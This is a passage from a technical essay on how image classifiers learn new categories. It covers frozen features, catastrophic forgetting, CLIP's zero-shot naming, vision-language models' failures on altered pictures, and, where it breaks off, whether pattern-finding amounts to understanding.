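Those results date from 2017, and features have improved a great deal since. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, froze several networks and trained new output layers on 11 collections, which include cars, flowers, textures, satellite images and ImageNet itself. This table shows the average accuracy across the collections:

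| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images only | 45.8% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| DINOv3, images only | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core-L, images and class names | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

DINOv3 is a successor to DINO and learned without labels. PE-Core-L is a vision-language model, so it can also use the name of a class. Bensaid and colleagues treat the name as equivalent to a certain number of photographs, $\kappa$, and include it in the average:

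$$c_k = \frac{n\,\bar{h}_k + \kappa\, t_k}{n + \kappa}$$

where $\bar{h}_k$ is the average of the $n$ photographs and $t_k$ is the representation of the name. When they classified images by the nearest average, the best value of $\kappa$ was between 4 and 8 for the vision-language models they tested. For PE-Core-L it was 8, so with one photograph the name accounts for eight-ninths of the average, and with 16 photographs for a third.

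The accuracies in the table come from trained output layers, and plain averages would probably be somewhat less accurate. The networks' pre-training may also have included many of these categories, or even some of the same pictures. The table is therefore a good guide to what it takes to add an everyday category to a broadly trained network, but not to what a dogs-only network could do with 16 photographs of trucks.

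Computing the features takes much longer than training the output layer on them. With 16 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Bensaid and colleagues trained the output layer in 4.5 seconds on a consumer GPU. They used ten altered versions of each photograph, or 160,000 images in all. At the speed they report for PE-Core-L, about 100 images a second, the frozen network would need 27 minutes to compute the features.

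One frozen network can serve many tasks this way. *DINOv3* (2025) tests a network with 7 billion weights, using a separate output layer for each of 12 image collections. The network scored 95.0 per cent on car models and 97.0 per cent on pet breeds, and averaged 93.0 per cent across all 12. Seven years earlier, Kornblith and colleagues' best score on car models was 93.3 per cent, which required fine-tuning a whole network.

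### Why new training erases old categories

Fine-tuning a network on new categories can make its accuracy on the old ones collapse within a few passes through the training data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If a network trained on dogs is fine-tuned using only truck photographs, every step raises the truck score and lowers the scores for all the dog breeds, with no dog photographs to counteract the change. The shared layers change too, and a filter that used to respond to muzzles may end up responding to bumpers.

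Freezing the shared layers protects the features but doesn't fix the scores. If the new row trains only on trucks, it can learn to give every picture a high truck score. That is why half of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier calculation showed other things. Class averages avoid this problem because each one depends only on photographs of its own class.

The safest remedy is to retrain on all the images, old and new, every time a new category is added. At 40 hours per retraining, adding 100 categories to ResNet-50 one by one would take about 170 days on a single GPU. This method also requires keeping all the old images.

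Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), needs no old photographs. It adds a penalty to the new loss for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

$\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after the old training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old answers are to that weight. It is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the label with respect to the weight.

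Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after training on dogs, and $F$ is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The truck task only requires the weights to add up to 4, and its loss is half the squared shortfall. Ordinary training moves both weights to 2. The damage to the dog task, measured as $\frac{1}{2}\sum F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$, is then 5.05. With the penalty at $\lambda = 1$, the weights end up at about 1.02 and 2.80. They add up to 3.82, so the network learns the truck task almost as well, and the damage to the dog task is only 0.16.

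The method works best when the new task can use weights that the old one hardly needs. It has a more basic weakness when the aim is a single list of classes. The penalty keeps the weights near their old values, but the network never trains on dogs and trucks together, so it gets no training in telling them apart.

Replay deals with this by mixing some old photographs into the new training. The best-known early version is iCaRL, from *iCaRL: Incremental Classifier and Representation Learning* by Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016). For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it keeps 2,000 old images, which allows 200 per class when there are ten classes but only 20 when there are 100. iCaRL chooses images whose average representation is close to the average for the whole class. As the network learns new classes, iCaRL also trains it to reproduce its earlier outputs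 for the old ones, a form of knowledge distillation. It then assigns each image to the class with the nearest average instead of using the output layer, which tends to favour the most recently learned classes.

### Adding classes in steps

Researchers usually compare these remedies on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training and 100 test images per class. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a common version of the test, in which the network receives the classes in groups of 5, 10 or 20. After each group, researchers test the network on all the classes it has seen so far, without telling it which group an image comes from.

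*Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to report the result. One is the accuracy after the last step. The other is the average of the accuracies after every step, which is usually higher because the network has fewer classes to confuse in the early steps. A network that scores 95, 90 and 85 per cent after three steps has a final accuracy of 85 per cent but an average of 90 per cent.

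*REDAR* (2026) uses a variant in which the network first learns 50 classes together and then receives the other 50 in 2, 5 or 10 steps. It reports these average accuracies:

| Method | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, from 2016 | 60.3% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| REDAR, from 2026 | 67.6% | 64.4% | 61.5% |
| All 100 classes together | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

Splitting the same 50 classes into ten steps instead of two raised iCaRL's average forgetting, which measures the loss of accuracy on earlier classes, from 28.5 to 68.3 per cent. The newer method's forgetting rose only from 23.7 to 30.2 per cent, but after ten steps the method was still 11 points below a network that learned all the classes together.

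The problem is harder still for a network that starts from random weights and keeps no old images. In *Geometry-Anchored Transport Framework for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), the best method had a final accuracy of 53.2 per cent on 100 ImageNet classes added in 10 steps, and 44.7 per cent with 20 steps.

A large pre-trained network can learn new categories with little forgetting. *Miles* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93.9 per cent on CIFAR-100, with the classes added in ten steps, and forgetting of 3.1 per cent. On 200 bird species, average accuracy was almost the same with 10 steps (93.0 per cent) as with 50 (92.9 per cent). Pre-trained features need little adjustment, so learning new classes overwrites less. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) notes that researchers typically make only very small updates to a pre-trained network, which keeps its features nearly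 constant from one group of classes to the next.

These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because the network has often learned the "new" categories already. Many of these tests start from a network trained on ImageNet, which covers a large share of CIFAR-100's animals, vehicles and household objects, so the network is mostly learning names for things it could already tell apart. A network trained only on dogs would have to change its features much more to learn trucks, houses and mushrooms one after another, and would probably forget more.

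Some loss of accuracy is also unavoidable when the list of classes grows, even if the network forgets nothing, because there are more wrong answers to choose from. Snell and colleagues tested their network on handwritten characters, giving it one example of each. Its accuracy was 98.8 per cent with 5 characters and 96.0 per cent with 20.

### The price of a broad representation

Cheap output rows depend on someone having paid for good features. Researchers describe how that price relates to accuracy with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of many training runs. In vision, a typical one is

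$$E(C) = a\,C^{-b} + c$$

where $E$ is the error, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the task. The error never falls below $c$, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If $b$ is 0.35, halving the part of the error above $c$ takes about seven times as much computation. More computation helps only if the number of weights and training images grows with it, and curves for the amount of data have a similar shape.

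Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues fitted curves of this kind in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021). Their largest network, with two billion weights, reached 90.45 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. With only ten labelled images per class it reached 84.86 per cent, so the extra computation in pre-training also reduced the number of labels needed later.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues compared published results in several fields, including image classification, and concluded that progress along the same lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. In an IEEE Spectrum article the next year, they estimated that halving the error on ImageNet takes more than 500 times as much computation. They extrapolated that a network with 5 per cent error would cost about $100 billion to train.

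However, reaching a given accuracy takes less computation over time. Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that better methods halve the computation needed about every nine months, which would be a 256-fold saving over six years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. At 25 months, the saving over six years would be only about sevenfold.

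The copy of ResNet-50 that PyTorch distributes scores 76.1 per cent on ImageNet with its original training recipe and 80.9 per cent with a newer one, although both versions have the same number of weights and take the same number of operations to classify an image. Some of that gain may have come from longer training, which takes more computation.

So far, Thompson and colleagues have been right that progress would need far more computation, but the limit they expected has not stopped computation from growing. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that the computation used to train notable AI systems had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, and Epoch AI later put the growth for leading models at four to five times a year. Those figures cover AI in general, and much of the growth has been in language models. The forecast for ImageNet is hard to test because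 some of its labels are wrong and many of its photographs show several objects, so even a perfect network would have some correct answers marked wrong.

The warning also concerns the cost of setting new accuracy records, not of adding trucks to an existing network. Spending on large models has made adding categories cheaper, because it takes fewer labelled photographs. With 16 per class, Bensaid and colleagues got 84.7 per cent on ImageNet from PE-Core-L's frozen features. The original ResNet-50 recipe gets 76.1 per cent from about 1,280 per class, 80 times as many. This comparison leaves out the other images needed to train PE-Core-L, but someone who downloads the finished network doesn't have to collect them.

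### Looking for a classifier that already exists

Another way to get a truck detector is to find one that somebody else has trained. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to search Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. Reading the descriptions often doesn't help, because of 1.2 million models on the site, over 30 per cent had no description page and another 29 per cent had an empty one.

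Their method identifies a class by the logits its output produces on a fixed set of 4,000 photographs, which they run through every classifier. To search for "dog", they use CLIP to score how well each photograph matches the word, then look for an output with a similar pattern of scores. An output for dogs should be high on the same photographs that CLIP matches with "dog", however the classifier's owner labelled it. They compare only the photographs with the highest scores for the word, because the rest add mostly noise.

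In a test collection of 1,500 classifiers, each trained on some of ImageNet's classes, the first result recognised the requested category in 43.8 per cent of searches, and at least one of the first five did in 68.0 per cent. In searches of 71 classifiers downloaded from Hugging Face, the figures were 34.0 and 53.7 per cent. Kahana and colleagues expect the search to work less well for categories, such as medical ones, that are unlike anything in the 4,000 photographs.

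Cataloguing a model the size of ResNet-50 takes about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations, four times as many as adding the truck row. Cataloguing a million of them would take nearly nine times as many operations as training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but all later searches could use the catalogue. The person searching still has to test any match, since its output may be inaccurate or rely on a shortcut. A matching model is also awkward to combine with a dog classifier, because each network's probabilities are calculated as if one of its own classes must be correct. If one gives 90 per cent for "truck" and the other gives 90 per cent for "poodle", those figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

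### What each further category adds

The earlier figures make it possible to separate the fixed cost from the recurring one. If ResNet-50 gains $K$ new categories, each with its own output row and $n$ labelled photographs, the total number of operations is about

$$3.8 \times 10^{18} + K \times n \times 8.2 \times 10^{9}$$

With 1,000 photographs per category, adding a thousand categories takes only 0.2 per cent as much computation as the original training. The additions would match the original training at about 460,000 categories. Training a separate ResNet-50 from scratch for each new category, on a collection the size of ImageNet, would double the total computation with the first category.

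The number of labels grows much faster. A thousand categories with 1,000 photographs each need a million labels, nearly as many as ImageNet has. With 16 photographs each, they need 16,000 labels, which one person could produce in about 45 hours at ten seconds per label. A new category generally needs its own labels, although the number can be small, but it doesn't need its own large training run if the shared features suit it.

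The features of a network trained only on dogs may contain too little information about wheels and cabs to recognise trucks. If so, training the output row on more truck photographs won't help, and the options are to fine-tune the network or switch to one with broader training. Many broadly trained networks are free to download, so switching would usually cost less than collecting enough truck photographs for fine-tuning.

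## Broadly trained models that recognise categories by name

CLIP, which was trained on captioned images and appeared in several earlier comparisons, has no fixed list of classes. To have it recognise trucks, a user types "a photo of a truck". Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) because a conventional classifier needs new labelled images for every category outside its list, while the web already holds an enormous number of pictures with accompanying text.

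### An output layer made from words

CLIP consists of two networks trained together. The image encoder, a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a photograph into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. Training adjusts both encoders so that each photograph's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own caption, and away from the vectors for other captions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

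For photograph $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between photograph $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the classes. CLIP also uses the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the photographs. With batches of 32,768 pairs, every photograph had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

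Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write each photograph's caption word by word. Many different captions suit the same photograph, so the exact words are hard to predict. That network learned to recognise ImageNet's classes about twelve times more slowly than one that only had to match captions to photographs.

To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, and the text encoder turns the sentence for class $k$ into a list $t_k$. If $h$ is the image encoder's list for the photograph, the probability of class $k$ is

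$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad s_k = \cos(h, t_k)$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.20 to "truck", and the temperature is 0.01. The logits are 28, 22 and 20. Dividing every term by $e^{28}$ gives

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6} + e^{-8}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0025 + 0.0003} \approx 0.997$$

The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, but the low temperature magnifies the differences. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07. At that starting value, the same similarities would give "dog" only 57 per cent. Radford and colleagues stopped the temperature from falling below 0.01 because training could otherwise become unstable.

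The calculation is the same as in an ordinary output layer with weights $t_k/\tau$ and no constant. CLIP computes those weights from a sentence instead of learning them from labelled photographs, as an ordinary classifier does. Like an ordinary classifier, it cannot answer "none of these". If it is shown a house and the similarities to the three words are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, it gives "dog" a probability of 67 per cent. The user can fix this without photographs or training by adding the word "house". If the similarity to that word is 0.27, its probability is 99.9 per cent.

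The wording given to the text encoder affects accuracy. "Crane" names both a bird and a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in one collection of pet photographs, but the word could as easily mean an athlete. Captions are also rarely single words, and writing "A photo of a" before each name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the encoder's lists of numbers for 80 such sentences per class added another 3.5 points.

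### How well names worked in 2021

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. The best version classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. That matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of them. The best previous result for a similar method was 11.5 per cent.

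Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP, given only the category names, with linear classifiers built on the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Although the classifiers had the full labelled training set for each of 27 image collections, CLIP did better on 16 of them. It was more than 20 percentage points ahead on car models and dishes of food, but more than 10 behind on flowers and aircraft models. The researchers suspect that these differences mainly reflect how much of each subject CLIP's training data and ImageNet contained. CLIP did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours, recognising traffic signs, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

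On average, CLIP's classifiers made from names were as accurate as probes trained on its features with four labelled images per class. The number of images needed to match the names varied from less than one to 184 per class across collections, with a median of 5.4. Similarly, Bensaid and colleagues later found that a name helps as much as four to eight photographs when each image is assigned to the class with the nearest average. The word "dog" identifies the class, which a single photograph of a dog on a lawn with a ball can't do because the class could be any of the three.

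These scores are now history, since newer vision-language models such as PE-Core-L are more accurate.

### Generalisation or coverage?

Radford and colleagues used the term "zero-shot" loosely, to mean that CLIP was tested on image collections that were new to it, though it may have seen the categories in training. They gathered the training pairs of images and text by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, including every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. "Truck" is certainly common enough to be on that list, so CLIP has very probably learned from thousands of captioned pictures of trucks.

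Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested how much this prior exposure matters. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly the names of objects, scenes and actions, from 27 sets of test tasks and counted how often each occurred in five public training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair for a concept only if the caption contained the word and a separate image-tagging model found the thing in the picture. They required both because the caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5 to 36 per cent of pairs, depending on the training set.

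They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models: ten versions of CLIP and 24 models that generate images from text. In every case, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training pairs that contain the concept, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. Suppose $b$ is 8 points and accuracy is 40 per cent for concepts with 1,000 pairs. Accuracy would then be 48 per cent with 10,000 pairs and 56 per cent with 100,000. The first 8 points require 9,000 extra pairs and the next 8 require 90,000. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that so-called zero-shot performance comes largely from test concepts that were present in the training data.

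The researchers tested whether common concepts do better only because the training data contain near copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. They also found the line in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

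More than two-thirds of the concepts in the study almost never appeared in the training data, and mostly the same ones were rare in every training set. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected 130,000 images and tried 40 versions of CLIP on them. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, even though choosing among 290 names should be easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

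The study is good evidence that a category's frequency in the training data predicts accuracy, but weaker evidence about why. Rare categories tend to be narrow. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, and would probably be harder to identify than a dog even with equal numbers of photographs. The experiments with similar images and artificial captions don't remove this problem. A better test would change the number of wormsnakes in the training data and keep everything else the same.

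The line may also be less discouraging than "exponential" suggests. Diminishing returns are normal in this field, and the scaling laws for computation and data have a similar form. Larger versions of CLIP also narrowed the gap on rare concepts. Among them, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on rare concepts, so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy isn't fixed.

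Broad coverage in the training data doesn't remove the need to generalise. A model that has learned from 10,000 trucks still has to recognise a truck in a new photograph. CLIP can generalise to new images of old classes in this way without anyone having chosen "truck" as a class. Neither of these tests supports the more ambitious claim that it can recognise kinds of thing absent from its training, because the 290 concepts were rare in the training data but not absent. The formula doesn't apply to absent concepts either, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

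Someone could test that claim by removing every picture and every mention of trucks from the training data, retraining the model and typing "truck". The model would almost certainly fail, because its text encoder would have had no opportunity to learn what the word refers to. A fairer test would use a description, such as "a large vehicle with a cab in front and an open platform behind". Success would mean that the model had combined familiar parts into an object that was absent from its training data.

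### Broad training without names, and names with outlines

*DINOv3*, like the earlier DINO, is trained without captions or labels. One copy of the network (the student) learns to match the output of another (the teacher). According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), which uses the model as a baseline for ultrasound images, its developers at Meta trained it on 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. They then used the largest version to train a family of smaller ones.

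Its main technical novelty deals with a problem in large networks that train for a long time. The network computes a list of features for each small patch of an image, and as training continues these lists become less useful for locating things, even while the summary of the whole image is still improving. The remedy, called Gram anchoring, adds a penalty of the form

$$\lVert XX^{\top} - YY^{\top} \rVert^2$$

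Each row of $X$ holds the student's features for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $Y$ holds the teacher's, so each entry of $XX^{\top}$ is the similarity between two patches in the student. Suppose a patch of fur and a patch of grass have a similarity of 0.1 in the teacher, but their similarity in the student has risen to 0.5, which blurs the edge of the dog. That pair adds $(0.5 - 0.1)^2 = 0.16$ to the penalty each time it appears in the table. The penalty constrains only the similarities between patches, so the features themselves can still change.

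This training alone does not teach DINOv3 the names of categories. To name them, it needs labelled examples or a separate step that aligns its features with text. It needs very few examples, and in tests by Bensaid and colleagues, its features did better than CLIP's with one labelled image per class. A model can therefore learn broadly useful features without captions. The 1.7 billion public photographs selected for DINOv3's training must include many trucks, although nobody labelled them for the model.

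*SAM 3*, also from Meta, takes a short phrase such as "yellow truck", or an example of the object wanted, and finds every match in an image or video, marking the pixels that each one covers. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a design that separates recognising the concept from locating it and from following it between frames. People and AI models annotated the training data together. The paper reports twice the performance of earlier systems on a test that the same team built.

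It also reports that the model performs poorly on terms from outside the domains it trained on, and that fixing this takes further training. We would expect this if naming a category works mainly by calling up something the training data covered. A user can type any phrase, but the model may have nothing to match it with.

### Dogs with five legs

The general-purpose AI models that now answer questions about pictures can do more than CLIP. Some combine an image encoder with a large language model, and others are single networks trained on text and images together. They respond in sentences, so a user can ask one what a truck is for, a question an ordinary classifier can't answer. Developers publish little about these models' training images, so outsiders can't count how many show trucks or wormsnakes.

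A model's fluent answer to "How many legs does this dog have?" may come from the picture or from general knowledge, and both nearly always give the same answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) created pictures for which the two answers differ. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 well-known animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and checked every picture by hand. They altered familiar logos, flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions in similar ways.

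The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered pictures, all five named the subjects and counted their parts without a mistake. On the altered animals, they counted the legs correctly 2.1 per cent of the time. Their average over all seven kinds of picture was 17.1 per cent. The questions about illusions raise that average, because they allow only two answers and the models scored 50.9 per cent on them. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4 per cent.

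Three-quarters of all the answers would have been right for the normal version. The models also failed when Vo and colleagues asked directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They answered questions of this type correctly only a quarter of the time across all kinds of altered pictures.

The errors seem to arise after the image encoder. When Vo and colleagues trained a probe on encoder features, it got the leg count right 95.3 per cent of the time. A probe needs access to a model's internal values, so this result presumably comes from openly available models and not from the five in the main test. The encoder features contained the correct count, but the rest of the model gave a different answer. This resembles the latency problem that Baker and colleagues described in ordinary classifiers.

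The animal's identity is, in effect, a shortcut for counting its legs. It predicts the number in practically every photograph and fails only when somebody has altered the picture. Relying on it can even be sensible. If the visual evidence favours five legs over four by 20 to 1, but four-legged dogs outnumber five-legged ones by a million to 1, the odds are still 50,000 to 1 in favour of four. In an ordinary photograph, the apparent fifth leg would probably be a tail or part of another dog.

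That defence doesn't apply to all the results. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell, and asked the models how many marks that cell contained. No knowledge of the world applies to such a grid, yet the models were right only 22.4 per cent of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the neighbouring cells. Telling the models to rely only on the details of the image made little difference, although that instruction should have removed any doubt about what the question meant.

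Removing the background of the altered pictures raised average accuracy from 17.1 to 38.1 per cent, so the background caused part of the difficulty. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the models produced longer reasoning text, and then declined. One model could crop and enlarge the picture with software tools, but it used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

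### The same tests on newer models

An earlier set of tests used pictures with no familiar subject. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested whether models could tell if two large circles overlapped. The leading models of the time averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and GPT-4o made mistakes even when the gap between the circles was as wide as their radius. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) lists other tasks from the set, such as counting the points where two lines cross, naming the circled letter in a word and following coloured paths on a diagram like an underground map.

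The Chinese company ByteDance has published scores on both sets of tests for its own models and its competitors', in ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and the later *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026):

| Model | Altered familiar things | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4% | 77.2% |
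| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6% | 97.5% |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0% | 93.0% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4% | 98.6% |

The best models have nearly solved the simple shapes, so "blind" no longer describes them. The altered pictures remained much harder, but the best score in the table is more than four times the average that Vo and colleagues measured in 2025. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects published scores, lists 83.6 per cent for a newer ByteDance model, Seed 2.1 Pro. The other companies have also released newer models, so the table doesn't show what their latest models can do.

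An inability to count doesn't explain the low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 91.0 per cent on CountBench, an ordinary counting test, but none scored above about 30 per cent on the altered pictures.

There are reasons for some caution about the table. ByteDance chose which results to publish, and took some of its competitors' figures from the competitors' own reports. The test conditions also differ from those used by Vo and colleagues, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 16.0 per cent in their test. The altered pictures have been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

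*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested such training on two small open models, using simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. Both models had scored zero on the altered animals before training, and afterwards they scored between 22 and 35 per cent, depending on the model and the training method. The gains were smaller and less consistent on altered things other than animals. The models had learned to count legs, but had hardly learned to stop assuming that things look as they usually do. Seed2.0 Pro's 77.4 per cent covers logos, flags and boards as well as animals, so practice with legs alone couldn't explain that score, though practice with each kind of picture might.

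New pictures avoid that doubt. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs, each with a normal picture and a version with one feature added or removed, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. They asked 16 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 open models) to choose the right number from four options. Nearly all the tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

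| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best open model | not given here | 64.6% |

Of the wrong answers on altered pictures, 77 per cent gave the usual number. The models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing, compared with roughly a fifth to a third of the time when there was an extra one. Accuracy by subject ranged from 20 per cent for insects and other bugs to 82 per cent for houses.

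Each of the human figures is the majority answer of 25 people who saw the picture for a few seconds. If each person were right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. The figures therefore show that the pictures are clear enough to count from, but not how well one person does. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, people with a time limit scored from about 45 to 96 per cent.

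Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the trigger must be in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. A warning that some images were altered raised it by the same amount, to 53.8 per cent. Wrong answers were associated with lower attention to the parts to be counted, meaning that the model gave those patches less weight when it combined information from across the image. Artificially increasing that weight reduced the errors.

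Turning on reasoning raised scores by only 3.8 points on average in the four open models tested with it. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were not tested this way, so their low scores don't show how well they do when they reason first. ByteDance's table, which includes several models run at their highest reasoning setting, suggests that scores vary widely among reasoning models.

Models also differ widely on a test of cause and effect. In VPCT, a model sees a drawing of a ball above some ramps and has to predict which of three buckets the ball will land in. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* reports scores of 90 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 76 for Seed2.0 Pro, 56 for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Claude Opus 4.5. Guessing would score about 33. Inferring causes is part of understanding under the working definition used here. These models all recognise dogs and trucks easily, but on this small example of causal inference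 they ranged from very good to no better than chance.

### The dog network beside a model trained on everything

Some of CLIP's image encoders were modified versions of ResNet-50, so the kind of network that can learn 120 dog breeds can also learn to match trucks to the word "truck". Motherboard's "and that's it" therefore describes a way of training, not a limit of the network's design.

But CLIP is no evidence that training on dogs alone would have been enough. Its training set was up to 4,500 times as large as the set of all ImageNet's dog photographs, and Radford and colleagues deliberately tried to cover everything that has a common name. CLIP's largest vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, equivalent to more than eight years on a single GPU. CLIP also relied on human labelling, because people had already written the 400 million texts for other purposes.

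Adding words to the dog network wouldn't make up for its narrow training. If someone froze the network and trained a text encoder to match its features to captions of every kind, the word "truck" would end up close to the features that trucks produce. If those features differ from the ones that houses and buses produce, the combined system could name trucks even though no one had trained a truck detector on labelled images. But if the network gives trucks and houses the same representation, as in the example with muzzles and wheels, the system can't distinguish them, whatever the captions. The image encoder would then have to train on pictures in which that distinction matters, and it would no longer be a network trained only on dogs.

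## Whether pattern-finding amounts to general intelligence

The popular case against worrying about AI often begins with something like the dog classifier and ends with AI as a whole. It has these steps:

1. An image classifier finds patterns in its training images.
2. Finding patterns is not understanding.
3. Today's AI systems only find patterns.
4. A system without understanding cannot become the general intelligence that people fear.
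5. Therefore today's AI cannot become that intelligence.

People who make this argument rarely state the fourth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The first step is true. The next two depend on what "pattern" means. In a narrow sense, a pattern is a surface cue, such as the snow behind a wolf. Detecting such cues plainly isn't understanding, so the second step holds, but the third is doubtful because even an ordinary classifier can have units that detect how a dog's head joins its neck. In a broad sense, a pattern is any regularity, including the law of gravity. Today's AI certainly finds such patterns, but physicists do too, so the second step is no longer obvious.

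### Abstraction from examples

Philosophers argued about how a mind gets general ideas from particular examples long before neural networks existed. John Locke thought that the general idea of a triangle had to cover equilateral and scalene triangles without being either, and George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea. In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that deep convolutional networks show how general ideas can be formed from examples. Each layer converts its input into a form that varies less with irrelevant differences, such as position, angle and size. After enough layers, very different pictures of triangles have similar representations, even though no single picture looks like all of them. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction.

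The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 is a small example, since its later units discard the direction the head faces and keep the head.

One objection is that networks often discard the wrong things. When a ResNet-50 classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, it has treated the cat's shape as irrelevant. But training on repainted pictures largely corrected this, so the network's design doesn't determine what it discards. Buckner also argues only that these networks perform one kind of abstraction that philosophers have found puzzling. He doesn't credit them with every other ability people use in thinking, such as understanding what trucks are for as well as what they look like from all sides.

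### Models of how things work

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) distinguish recognising patterns from building models that represent what causes what. In their view, people learn quickly because they start with some grasp of physical objects and other people's intentions, build causal explanations from it, and recombine familiar parts. Someone who sees a single Segway can recognise others, name its parts and make a good guess at how to ride it.

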